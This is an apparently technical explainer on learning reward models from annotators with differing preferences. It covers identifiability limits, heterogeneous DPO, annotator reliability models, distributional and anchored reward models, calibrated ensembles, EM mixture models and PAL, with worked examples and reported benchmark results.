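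Raheja and Pochhi draw a stronger contrast, citing a result they credit to Qin and colleagues: pairwise preferences cannot identify the mix of annotator types, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary. This is right for a method that has to work on every population from one anonymous comparison per person. But two groups are generically identifiable without rankings, and in the example of detailed and brief responses, a second comparison by the same person revealed the same conflict a ranking would have. The important thing is to link judgments made by the same person, and a ranking is a convenient way to do that.

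### Finding groups does not settle average utility

A developer might want to know which response has the higher average utility, as well as who disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always determine this from anonymous comparisons. Their proof uses an example with two responses and two groups of equal size. Everyone gives response A a utility of 0. The table shows two populations that differ in how they value response B.

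| Population | Utility of B to one half | Utility of B to the other half | Average utility of B | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

In this model, people always choose the response they prefer, so both populations produce the same data and any method must give the same answer for both. B is better than A on average in the first population but worse in the second, so that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

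Annotator identifiers would not solve this problem. In both populations, half of the people always choose B and the other half always choose A, so a developer could identify the two groups perfectly and still not know which response is better on average. Comparisons show how strongly people feel only if strength of preference affects how consistently they choose.

Some randomness in people's choices therefore helps, but not enough. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the impossibility result to any preference model in which the probability of a choice changes continuously with the reward gap, including Bradley-Terry. In one argument, they take any population and make its preferences stronger but rarer. If everybody prefers A to B by a gap of 1, A wins 73% of comparisons. If 1% of people prefer A by a gap of 100 and the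 rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but A wins only 50.5%. Making the preferences even stronger and rarer can bring A's win rate as close to 50% as we like without changing the average gap.

So no fixed number of anonymous comparisons is enough to rank average rewards better than chance in every population. This is compatible with the theorem about two groups and five responses because that theorem assumes unlimited data.

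Ratings avoid the problem more directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained with least squares to predict people's utilities learns the average utility of each response, even without data on who gave which rating. This is because the mean of a set of values is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. In the example above, ratings of 3 and −1 would distinguish the first population from the second.

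The proof assumes that people report utilities on a common scale, but real ratings are less consistent. Random errors can be large, as the repeated ratings in PRISM show, though they would average out over many ratings. Averaging would not remove stable differences in how people use the scale. If one group uses the whole slider and another stays near the middle, the first will have more influence over the average, even if both groups care equally.

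### What annotator information buys

Shirali and colleagues study how much a developer can gain from different kinds of information about annotators. They want a single policy that maximizes the average reward across user types, minus the usual KL penalty. They focus on direct methods such as DPO.

Two judgments from the same person are enough for an approximate correction. If people's gaps for a pair have an average of $\bar\Delta$ and a variance of $V$, the share choosing the first response is roughly

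$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(\Delta_i)\big]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

Standard DPO in effect uses only the first term. When $\bar\Delta$ is positive, the second derivative $\sigma''$ is negative, so disagreement pulls the share toward 50% and DPO underestimates the average gap. For example, if half of people have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 2, the average gap is 1. The first term alone predicts a share of 73%, while the true share and the corrected estimate are both about 69%. Shirali and colleagues estimate $V$ from how often the same person makes matching choices, because the usual kinds of estimator can't recover it from anonymous data.

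A small simulation tested the correction with 40 possible responses and three types of user. Standard DPO favored a compromise response, while the corrected version favored the responses with the highest average reward. But the approximation is only good when people's reward gaps are fairly close together, so the correction is least reliable when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the college-application example, the true mean and variance would give an impossible probability of −0.16.

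The most informative dataset that they consider has a judgment from every user type on every pair. With this dataset, a direct method can be consistent, meaning that it converges on the optimal policy as the data grow. The trick is to train only on pairs where all the types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everybody chooses the first response and not the second are

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose the first})}{P(\text{all choose the second})}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big),$$

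so dividing the log-odds by the number of types gives the average gap. Suppose one type chooses the first response 90% of the time and another chooses it 30% of the time. Both choose the first response in 27% of cases and both choose the second in 7%. Half of $\log(27/7)$ is 0.675, which is exactly the average of the two types' own gaps, 2.20 and −0.85. An ordinary fit to the pooled share of 60% would give 0.405.

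This method discards the other 66% of the data, and the discarded share grows with the number of types. If ten types were all nearly indifferent, only about one pair in 500 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues proved that when there are more than three equally common types and people follow the Bradley-Terry model, any direct loss that reliably finds the optimal policy has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Roughly, this is because populations with the same average gap can split in very different proportions, so the splits would mislead a loss that tracks only the average.

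A developer therefore has to accept a trade-off. The approximate correction uses all the data but doesn't converge on the right policy. A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each annotator type, average the models' scores and relabel the comparisons with the average. This also uses all the data and does converge on the right policy, but it requires more training and storage, as well as knowing or inferring each annotator's type.

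Shirali and colleagues tested the consistent loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF, relabelled by three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They measured how often each model ordered a pair of responses the same way as the true average reward.

| Training data | Reward model | Policy trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment per pair, from a random type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
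| A unanimous judgment from all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

The improvement is 4.3 percentage points in both cases, but the experiment avoided the method's main drawback, which is losing the pairs on which annotators disagree. The three simulated users answered each pair repeatedly until they all agreed. Real annotators with stable preferences might never agree, and asking them repeatedly would be expensive. The second row also used at least three times as many judgments, which may account for some of the improvement.

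### A dissenter can look like a bad worker

Developers who record annotator identifiers often use them to estimate which annotators are reliable. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method described in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal et al., 2026), gives each annotator a probability of following the shared reward $r$ and assumes that the annotator otherwise follows its negative, $-r$. An annotator with a probability of one half answers at random. The model is mathematically the same as the mixture of two opposed groups, but it treats the second group's reward as a mistake.

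Shejole and colleagues use a related model. Worker $s$ has a competency score $c_s$ between −1 and 1, and she prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(c_s\,(r(a)-r(b))\big).$$

A score of 1 describes an ideal worker, 0 a spammer who answers at random, and −1 an "adversarial" worker. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and estimating the workers' scores. A worker's score rises when she chooses responses that currently have high rewards and falls when she chooses those with low rewards. The algorithm then weights her judgments by her score when it updates the rewards.

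This makes sense if the task has a right answer and some workers are careless or malicious. But the formula would give the same score of −1 to a sincere annotator whose preferences are the opposite of the consensus, and her judgments would then count as votes for the responses she rejected. Suppose 70% of people choose the detailed response 90% of the time and the other 30% choose it 10% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives the detailed response a lead of 0.66, which reflects some of the disagreement. The reliability model can fit the data perfectly with a lead of 2.20 and a score of −1 for each person in the minority, so the reward would be the same as if everyone shared the majority's preferences.

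If the two groups were equally large, the data would not show which one was adversarial. Reversing all the rewards and all the competency scores leaves every probability unchanged, so the answer would depend on the starting values or prior assumptions.

Partial dissent causes a different problem. An annotator may agree with the majority about facts but have the opposite taste in style. If her agreements and disagreements balance out, her score will be near 0, and the algorithm will ignore even her judgments about facts.

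Repeated questions can separate this annotator from a spammer, whose answers are unstable, but not from an adversary, who is also consistent. To tell a dissenter from an adversary, a developer could include some questions with verifiable answers, such as arithmetic. Someone who dislikes long responses should still get the arithmetic right, while an adversary who reverses every answer would not. Shejole and colleagues note that many crowdsourcing platforms already test workers on questions with known answers, although they designed their own method to avoid the expense. Such a test helps only if the known answers are facts, because testing workers against the opinions of the majority or the developer would remove dissenters before anyone could study them.

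### What to collect

The easiest improvement is to record an identifier for each annotator, which can be an arbitrary number that doesn't reveal who the person is. This helps little unless each person makes several judgments. Under the simplifying assumption that all pairs test the same preference, $K$ groups have $K$ choice rates and $K-1$ free sizes, so a developer needs at least $2K-1$ judgments per person to estimate them. Real preferences vary along several dimensions, so estimating them takes more judgments. The order of the responses should be random, because otherwise people who always click on the left would look like a group with shared tastes.

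Different people also need to judge some of the same pairs. Otherwise, a developer can't tell whether they disagree or just saw different responses. Community Alignment meets both requirements. Annotators who rank several responses to shared prompts would provide more linked comparisons, as long as the developer keeps each ranking whole.

Ratings are worth collecting alongside comparisons if the developer cares about strength of preference. With both from the same person, the developer can check whether she chooses more consistently between responses when her ratings of them are further apart. Shirali and colleagues also suggest questionnaires for inferring an annotator's type. With a fixed budget, more judgments per person usually means fewer people, so a dataset that describes each annotator well may contain too few members of a small group to describe that group.

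## How can a reward model represent disagreement without naming groups?

Most preference datasets do not link judgments to the people who made them, so developers usually cannot sort annotators into groups. They can still represent disagreement by training a reward model to give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They can also train several reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the share of functions that score one higher matches the share of people who prefer it.

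### A distribution in place of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the first approach distributional preference learning. The reward model still takes a prompt and a response, but it outputs a probability distribution over the response's utility to different people. The spread should reflect hidden context, such as differences between annotators, rather than a lack of data, so collecting more comparisons should not eliminate it.

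In the mean-and-variance version, the distribution is a bell curve, and the network outputs a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$ for response $a$. To predict a comparison, the model in effect draws a utility from each response's curve and checks which is higher. The difference between two independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, so

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

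where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the response that the annotator chose. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the better response should win 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it should win only 64% of the time.

One pair is not enough to determine the standard deviations, because a 64% share fits either a small gap with narrow curves or a large gap with wide ones. They have to be estimated from how a response fares against many others. In the earlier simulation, options from 0.8 up were worth a lot to half the population and nothing to the rest. Option 0.9 therefore beats options 0.1 and 0.7 each half the time, although option 0.7 always beats option 0.1. No set of single scores fits this pattern, but a wide distribution for option 0.9 comes much closer. The trained models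 learned wide distributions for the options above 0.8.

If two responses have equal means, the formula gives 50% whatever their standard deviations are, so an evenly split pair can't help the model estimate the spread. To learn that a response is contested, the model needs comparisons between it and clearly better or worse responses. In practice, few responses appear in more than one comparison, so the model has to pool data from similar responses.

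Drawing the two utilities independently is also unrealistic, because an annotator judges both responses by the same tastes. Suppose half of people value a brief response at 1 and the other half at 0, and fixing a typo makes it worth 0.1 more to everyone. Everyone then prefers the corrected version. But even with the right distribution for each version, the model would predict that only 75% do, because a quarter of the time it would compare one person's low opinion of the corrected version with another person's high opinion of the original.

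### Two camps under one bell curve

A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't show two camps. If half the population values a response at 1 and half at 0, a curve with that population's mean and spread peaks at 0.5, a value nobody holds. A population with most opinions near the middle could have the same mean and spread, and therefore the same curve.

The categorical version can tell these populations apart. The developer chooses $n$ evenly spaced utility values $u_1,\dots,u_n$, and the network outputs the probability $p_i(a)$ that response $a$ has utility $u_i$. The predicted chance that an annotator chooses $a$ over $b$ is

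$$P(a\succ b)=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_i(a)\,p_j(b),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i>u_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability. This model can put half the probability at 0 and half at 1. Comparisons support that shape if the response meets opponents that everybody values about equally. Against opponents worth 0.3 and 0.7, a response with two camps wins 50% of the time in both cases. The bell curve with the same mean and spread predicts 66% and 34%.

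Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten utility values in their categorical model. To stabilise training, they added a bonus for spreading probability evenly across these values, which discourages distributions with two sharp peaks. The model also gives each response its own distribution, so it can show that two responses both divide people, but not whether the same people like both.

### Measuring hidden context

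Both versions yield a measure of how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}[\hat{\mathcal D}(a)]\big]}.$$

$\hat{\mathcal D}(a)$ is the predicted distribution for response $a$, and $\hat\mu(a)$ is its mean. The numerator is the variance in mean utility across responses, and the denominator adds the average variance within each response's distribution. If these two variances are 3 and 1, $r^2$ is 0.75, and hidden context accounts for the other quarter of the total variance.

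Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the measure on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where they knew that combining helpfulness and harmlessness judgments created hidden context.

| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict, but $r^2$ is hard to interpret without a reference. A value of 0.53 corresponds to mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other, perhaps partly because of the bonus for spreading probability. Random labelling errors also lower $r^2$. GPT-3.5 relabelled half the data, and it agreed with the original human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion. The single-criterion models also trained on each comparison twice, while the combined model trained on each only once, which may have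 exaggerated the difference.

The categorical model preferred a harmful response on 32.1% of 187 test prompts when each response was scored by the mean of its distribution. Scoring by the 1st percentile instead cut that share to 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for the standard model.

When people have different tastes, scoring responses by a low percentile of utility gives the most weight to those who like a response least, but comparisons alone don't show who those people are. In the college example, if the response without grant information has utility 0, the response with it has utility −1 for the 80% and +10 for the 20%, so a low percentile favors leaving the information out. If we set the response with the information to 0, the other response has utility 1 for the 80% and −10 for the 20%, so a low percentile favors including it. Both descriptions imply the same choices between the two responses.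 To decide between the descriptions, a developer would need people to judge responses against a fixed standard.

### Anchors for the mean and the variance

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds such a standard to the mean-and-variance model. It first shows that comparisons alone can't determine the means and standard deviations, because adding a constant to every mean changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict a 76% share for the better response, as do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10.

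This ambiguity does not affect $r^2$ or the ranking of responses by percentile if the same constants apply to every prompt. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constants could differ between prompts. A developer could then rank the responses to one prompt but couldn't tell which of two prompts people disagree about more.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two yes-or-no labels per response, called anchors, which record whether its utility reaches a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. We can think of these as "acceptable" and "good". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of people who would say yes, and let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. The model implies that $z_k=(\mu-\tau_k)/\sigma$, which gives two equations in two unknowns:

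$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1.$$

With the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" at 0 and 1, a response that 84% of people find acceptable and 50% find good has a mean and standard deviation of about 1. A response that 69% find acceptable and 50% find good also has a mean of about 1, but its standard deviation is about 2.

The training loss adds an anchor term to the mean-and-variance loss. The comparison term uses the share of annotators who chose each response, and the anchor term penalises wrong predictions of whether a response falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true means and standard deviations, but the guarantee is weak for large networks. At best, their error bound shrinks as $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller dataset, $d$ the number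 of features and $\alpha$ a measure of smoothness. With $\alpha=2$ and 3,000 features, a million times more data would reduce the bound by less than 1%.

A simulation supports the basic idea. When Fang and colleagues drew the anchor labels from known utility distributions, the model recovered the means and standard deviations better than a model trained on comparisons alone. The model was still clearly better when they randomly changed 40% of the anchor labels.

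Their experiments on language data replaced human anchors with scores from another reward model, Skywork, or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The table shows how often 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref picked the designated better response on the benchmark RewardBench.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy of the anchor source alone |
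|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.6% | – |
| Mean-and-variance, no anchors | 78.3% | – |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 93.1% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 86.1% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 81.7% |

Anchors improved accuracy, but this may be because they passed on the judgment of a more accurate model. The experiments did not test this explanation by training a Bradley-Terry model on the same extra labels. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors did slightly better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy barely changed, from 60.4% for Bradley-Terry to between 60.5% and 61.3% with anchors.

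Fang and colleagues also used each reward model to train a small language model with reinforcement learning, then scored its responses with a separate reward model. Response quality soon fell with the unanchored mean-and-variance model but stayed stable with the anchored models.

None of this shows that the learned variance measures human disagreement. Skywork gives each response a single score, so its labels contain no disagreement between people, and the variance learned from them partly reflects how hard its scores are to predict. Fang and colleagues also discarded pairs on which annotators split evenly, and both benchmarks treat one response in each pair as correct. A better test would collect anchor labels from people and check whether the predicted variance matches how much they disagree. This could require few ratings, since in principle each response needs a rating from only one randomly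 chosen person.

### An ensemble that splits as people do

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep ordinary reward functions but train several of them. Each function counts as a vote for whichever response it scores higher. With reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to one, the ensemble's share of votes for $y_1$ is

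$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big].$$

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, this share equals $p^*$, the share of people who prefer $y_1$. Its calibration error is the average of $(\hat p-p^*)^2$ over pairs.

Suppose people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ by 70:30, and an ensemble has ten equally weighted functions. If seven of them score $y_1$ higher, the error on this pair is 0. If eight do, it is 0.01. A single function can score only one of the two responses higher, so its error is at least 0.09. If people split 60:40 over another pair, six functions should score the majority's choice higher, and those six need not all come from the first seven.

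A small ensemble can come fairly close on every pair at once. To see why, pick $k$ people at random and use their own reward functions, equally weighted. For any pair, the number who prefer $y_1$ follows a binomial distribution, so the expected squared error is

$$\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k}\le\frac{1}{4k}.$$

Some choice of $k$ people must do at least as well as the average choice, so there is an ensemble with an error of at most $1/(4k)$, however large the population is. For ten functions this bound is 0.025, which corresponds to a typical discrepancy of about 16 percentage points. Reducing the discrepancy to 5 points could take 100 functions.

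The theorem doesn't give developers a way to find the ensemble, since they don't have people's reward functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

They therefore train one function at a time. They train the first so that the logistic function of its score gap matches the observed vote shares. For each pair, they then subtract the ensemble's share from the observed share and train a new function to predict this residual. They add the new function to the ensemble, reweight all the functions to minimize the squared error, and repeat. In the 70:30 example, the first function favors $y_1$, so the ensemble's share is 1 and the residual is −0.3. This pushes the second function toward $y_2$, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then match the pair exactly.

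The residual is 0 on pairs where the ensemble matches the votes. On those pairs, minimizing the loss doesn't push the new function toward people's preferences, even unanimous ones, so a policy trained on that function alone might behave in ways nobody wants. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove functions that disagree with people unusually often without losing much calibration. But for an ensemble with an error of 0.025, one version of the theorem guarantees the removal only of functions whose rate of disagreement with people exceeds 63% plus three times the lowest achievable rate.

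They trained ensembles of eight functions, based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. On each dataset, two to four functions were enough to get a lower error on held-out prompts than any single function could by always favoring one response. The improvement levelled off at around six functions.

That benchmark is easy to beat when people disagree a lot. If a share $m$ of annotators chooses the more popular response, the best single function has an error of $(1-m)^2$. Two equally weighted functions with opposite scores always predict 50%, so their error is $(m-\tfrac12)^2$. Averaged over pairs, the single function's error exceeds theirs by 0.75 minus the average $m$. The average $m$ is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, both below 75%, so on these datasets two opposite functions would beat the benchmark without having learned anything about the responses. The result is more impressive for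 PersonalLLM (76%), where ten reward models stand in for annotators, and for a set of Reddit summaries (84%). An ordinary Bradley-Terry model's probabilities would have been a harder benchmark, since such a model can also predict 70% for a 70:30 pair.

### What each method needs and offers

None of these methods requires annotator identifiers, so developers can apply them to many existing datasets.

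| Method | Training data | Output for a response | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-variance | Anonymous comparisons | Mean and spread | Flagging or penalising contested responses |
| Categorical | Anonymous comparisons | Probability of each utility level | Also detecting two camps |
| Anchored | Comparisons and ratings against two thresholds | Mean and spread on a fixed scale | Also comparing disagreement across prompts |
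| Pairwise calibration | Vote shares for each pair | One score per reward function | Training several policies |

Halpern and colleagues used only datasets with several votes per pair, but the vote shares are still noisy. For a pair with a true 70:30 split and four annotators, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble would have an average measured error of 0.0525. They show that this noise adds the same expected amount to every ensemble's error, so it doesn't change which ensemble is best. With sufficient data, one vote per pair would therefore be enough in principle.

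With a distributional model, a developer could send contested prompts to more annotators, or have the chatbot ask users what they want. But the developer still has to reduce each distribution to one number to train a single policy. With a calibrated ensemble, the developer trains a policy on each of its reward functions and can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or sample a policy at random according to the ensemble's weights.

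Random selection avoids the sharpening that affects a single policy. With a 70:30 split, $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, standard RLHF would give the majority's choice 99.98% of the time. If each policy in a calibrated ensemble always gives the response its own reward function scores higher, users get the majority's choice 70% of the time. However, this requires training and storing a separate policy for every function.

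### Matching every split need not recover real groups

A perfectly calibrated ensemble may still contain reward functions that match no one's preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer a detailed response to a brief one on one prompt, and 70% prefer a formal response to a casual one on another. The table shows two ensembles of ten functions each, grouped by which response they score higher on each prompt.

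| Ensemble | Detailed, formal | Detailed, casual | Brief, formal | Brief, casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In both ensembles, seven functions prefer the detailed response and seven prefer the formal one, so both match the votes exactly. If the real population looks like the second ensemble but a developer trains the first, three functions will combine tastes that nobody has, and no function will suit the 60% of people who want detailed casual answers or brief formal ones. Collecting more anonymous votes would not help, because no comparison involves both prompts.

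The same thing can happen within one prompt. Suppose half of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's first choice. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is the first choice of half the people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't show how many people like a response best out of several, and suggest asking annotators for rankings or for their favorite. They also say they are not trying to reconstruct hidden groups.

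How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the ensemble. If the system picks a policy at random for each prompt and there are only two kinds of response, users get each kind in the right proportion under either ensemble. If a user chooses one policy and keeps it, that policy has to combine tastes as she does, and calibration doesn't ensure that any policy in the ensemble will.

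## How do mixture reward models find groups of people?

If a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can look for real groups of people by fitting a mixture reward model, which has a reward function $r_k$ for each group $k$. Nobody labels the groups in advance, so training has to infer from people's choices who belongs together while also learning what each group wants.

### One group per person

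Suppose person $i$ makes $m_i$ comparisons, and in comparison $j$ she chooses $y^w_{ij}$ over $y^l_{ij}$. If she belongs to group $k$, the probability of all her choices together is

$$\ell_{ik}=\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}\sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^w_{ij})-r_k(x_{ij},y^l_{ij})\big).$$

The developer doesn't know her group, so the mixture likelihood averages over the groups, using their sizes $w_k$, and then multiplies over all $N$ people:

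$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\ell_{ik}.$$

Training looks for the reward functions and group sizes that make $L$ as large as possible.

The likelihood above puts the sum over groups outside the product over a person's comparisons, so each person draws a group once and that group governs all her choices. If the sum were inside that product, she would draw a group again for each comparison, and her choices would be independent of one another. In the earlier example of two equal groups that choose the detailed response 90% and 10% of the time, the likelihood above gives a 41% chance that one person chooses it twice in two comparisons, while the alternative gives 25%.

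### Expectation-maximization

Mixture reward models can find groups with expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between two easier problems. One is to work out which group each person probably belongs to, treating the current reward functions as known. The other is to train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on each group's data, treating the current group assignments as known.

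The E-step uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that person $i$ belongs to group $k$:

$$q_{ik}=\frac{w_k\,\ell_{ik}}{\sum_{l}w_l\,\ell_{il}}.$$

The M-step then retrains each reward function on everyone's comparisons, weighting person $i$'s comparisons by $q_{ik}$, and sets each group's size to the average of its membership probabilities.

For example, suppose an annotator makes three choices. One reward function, which favors detailed responses, gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Another, which favors brief responses, gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.448 and 0.072. If the groups are equally large, she belongs to the detail group with probability $0.448/(0.448+0.072)$, or 86%. In the next M-step, her comparisons have a weight of 0.86 in training the detail reward and 0.14 in training the brevity reward. Three more choices with the same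 probabilities would raise this probability to 97%.

This version of EM uses soft assignment. Hard assignment instead puts each person entirely in their most likely group, so all of this annotator's comparisons would go to the detail reward. It is simpler and takes less computation because each comparison trains only one reward function, but it treats doubtful membership as certain and can therefore exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose everybody is indifferent between detailed and brief responses and judges five pairs. Hard assignment can put the people who happened to choose the detailed response at least three times in one group and everyone else in another. On average, the first group chose the detailed response 69% of the time and the second 31%, so the algorithm finds two opposed groups where none exist. With enough people, maximizing $L$ would avoid this mistake.

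Chakraborty and colleagues use hard assignment in MaxMin-RLHF. Their rule compares the likelihoods $\ell_{ik}$ and does not use the group sizes. They tested it on 60 training users simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each of two groups. The algorithm had put every user in the correct group by the end of the fourth iteration.

That test was easy because Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of reward functions to two, the right number, and made the groups equally large. The simulated users within each group were all alike, and the two groups' instructions were near opposites. In one dataset, one group wanted concise answers and the other wanted very informative ones with full background. In another, one group wanted answers like those of a witty close friend and the other wanted unfriendly answers. The test shows that the algorithm can find clear groups when they exist, but not how it performs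 at a ratio of 10:1, where their single reward model served the minority worst, or in a population without distinct groups.

### Training a policy for each group

EM can also train policies without separate reward models. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) combined EM with DPO to infer hidden preference types and train a policy for each type at the same time.

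DPO treats a policy as a reward function, so we can replace each reward $r_k(x,y)$ in the mixture likelihood with $\beta\log\big(\pi_k(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_k$ is group $k$'s policy. The E-step then estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group from how well that group's policy explains her choices. The M-step trains every policy with the DPO loss, weighting each person's comparisons by her probability of belonging to that policy's group.

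With DPO, the developer has to train $K$ language models instead of $K$ reward models. Training normally starts from the reference policy, where every reward gap is zero. If all $K$ policies start there with equal weights, the E-step gives everybody the same chance of belonging to each group, the M-step trains every policy on the same weighted data, and the policies never separate. The developer therefore has to make them differ, for instance by assigning people to groups at random in the first round.

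Chidambaram and colleagues also argue that pairwise comparisons alone can be too little to separate the types, and suggest richer feedback that involves three responses. When two mixtures fit the data equally well, EM cannot determine which is correct, and the one it returns depends on its starting point.

### PAL treats people as blends

Real people may not fall neatly into groups. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, let each person be a blend of several typical users, which they call prototypes. They build on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950. In this model, each option is a point in a space, each person has an ideal point in the same space, and she tends to prefer whichever option is closer to it. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two responses and $a$ is her ideal point, then with a logistic curve

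$$P(x_1\succ x_2)=\sigma\big(\|x_2-a\|^2-\|x_1-a\|^2\big).$$

Suppose length is the only dimension, with a brief response at 1 and a detailed one at 4. Someone whose ideal is 2 is at squared distances of 1 and 4 from them, so she should choose the brief response 95% of the time. Someone whose ideal is 2.5 is indifferent because she is equally far from both.

The distance between two texts in a language model's internal representation may not match how people judge similarity, so PAL trains a network $f$ to map responses into a more suitable space. Everybody shares this network and the $K$ prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$. A person's own ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes,

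$$a^{(i)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w^{(i)}_k\,p_k,$$

where her weights are not negative and add up to one. In a second version of PAL, the prototypes depend on the prompt, which allows the same person to want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another. That version scores responses by the angle between the response and her ideal instead of the distance.

In PAL the weights describe a person's tastes, but in an ordinary mixture they describe uncertainty about her group. Suppose the gap in favor of the detailed response is +2 for one prototype and −2 for the other. In PAL's second version, someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has a gap of 1 and chooses the detailed response 73% of the time. Someone with equal weights has a gap of 0 and a 50% chance of choosing it every time. In an ordinary mixture, someone who is equally likely to belong to either group also starts with a 50% chance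 of choosing it. But after she chooses it once, the chance that she will choose it again rises to 79%, because her first choice is evidence about her group.

Training fits the shared parts to everyone's data and each person's weights to her own data. To adapt to a new person, the developer freezes the shared parts and fits only her $K$ weights, which takes few comparisons. With the two prototypes above, the developer has only one number to fit. If she chose the detailed response in 8 comparisons out of 10, the best-fitting weight on the first prototype would be about 0.85.

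A revised version, *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives a theoretical guarantee for a simplified model in which $f$ is linear. The number of comparisons needed per person grows with the number of prototypes $K$, whereas in an earlier analysis without prototypes it grew with the dimension $D$ of the representation. But this holds only when the number of people is at least on the order of $D^2$, or about a million for a 1,000-dimensional representation. This is a worst-case bound, so real data may require far fewer people. PAL also cannot represent anyone whose tastes lie outside the range the prototypes span. In the example, it would give a person with a gap of 4 a gap of at most 2.

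### Where PAL helps and where it does not

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts with simulated preferences, in which a majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority always preferred the shorter one. They compared it with ordinary DPO and with P-DPO, a 2024 method by Li and colleagues that personalizes DPO for individuals or clusters of users. The table shows how often each model predicted a person's choice.

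| Method | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, individual users | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, small network on frozen representations | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, with the underlying model also trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL's advantage over P-DPO is less than two percentage points for people in the training data and about 36 points for new people. The test on new people was uneven, because PAL received 10 comparisons from each of them, whereas P-DPO, as Chen and colleagues describe it, treats all new users alike. The result shows that a few comparisons are valuable. It is weaker evidence about whether prototypes use them better than another method would, especially since a single comparison between a long and a short summary can reveal which of these simulated groups someone belongs to.

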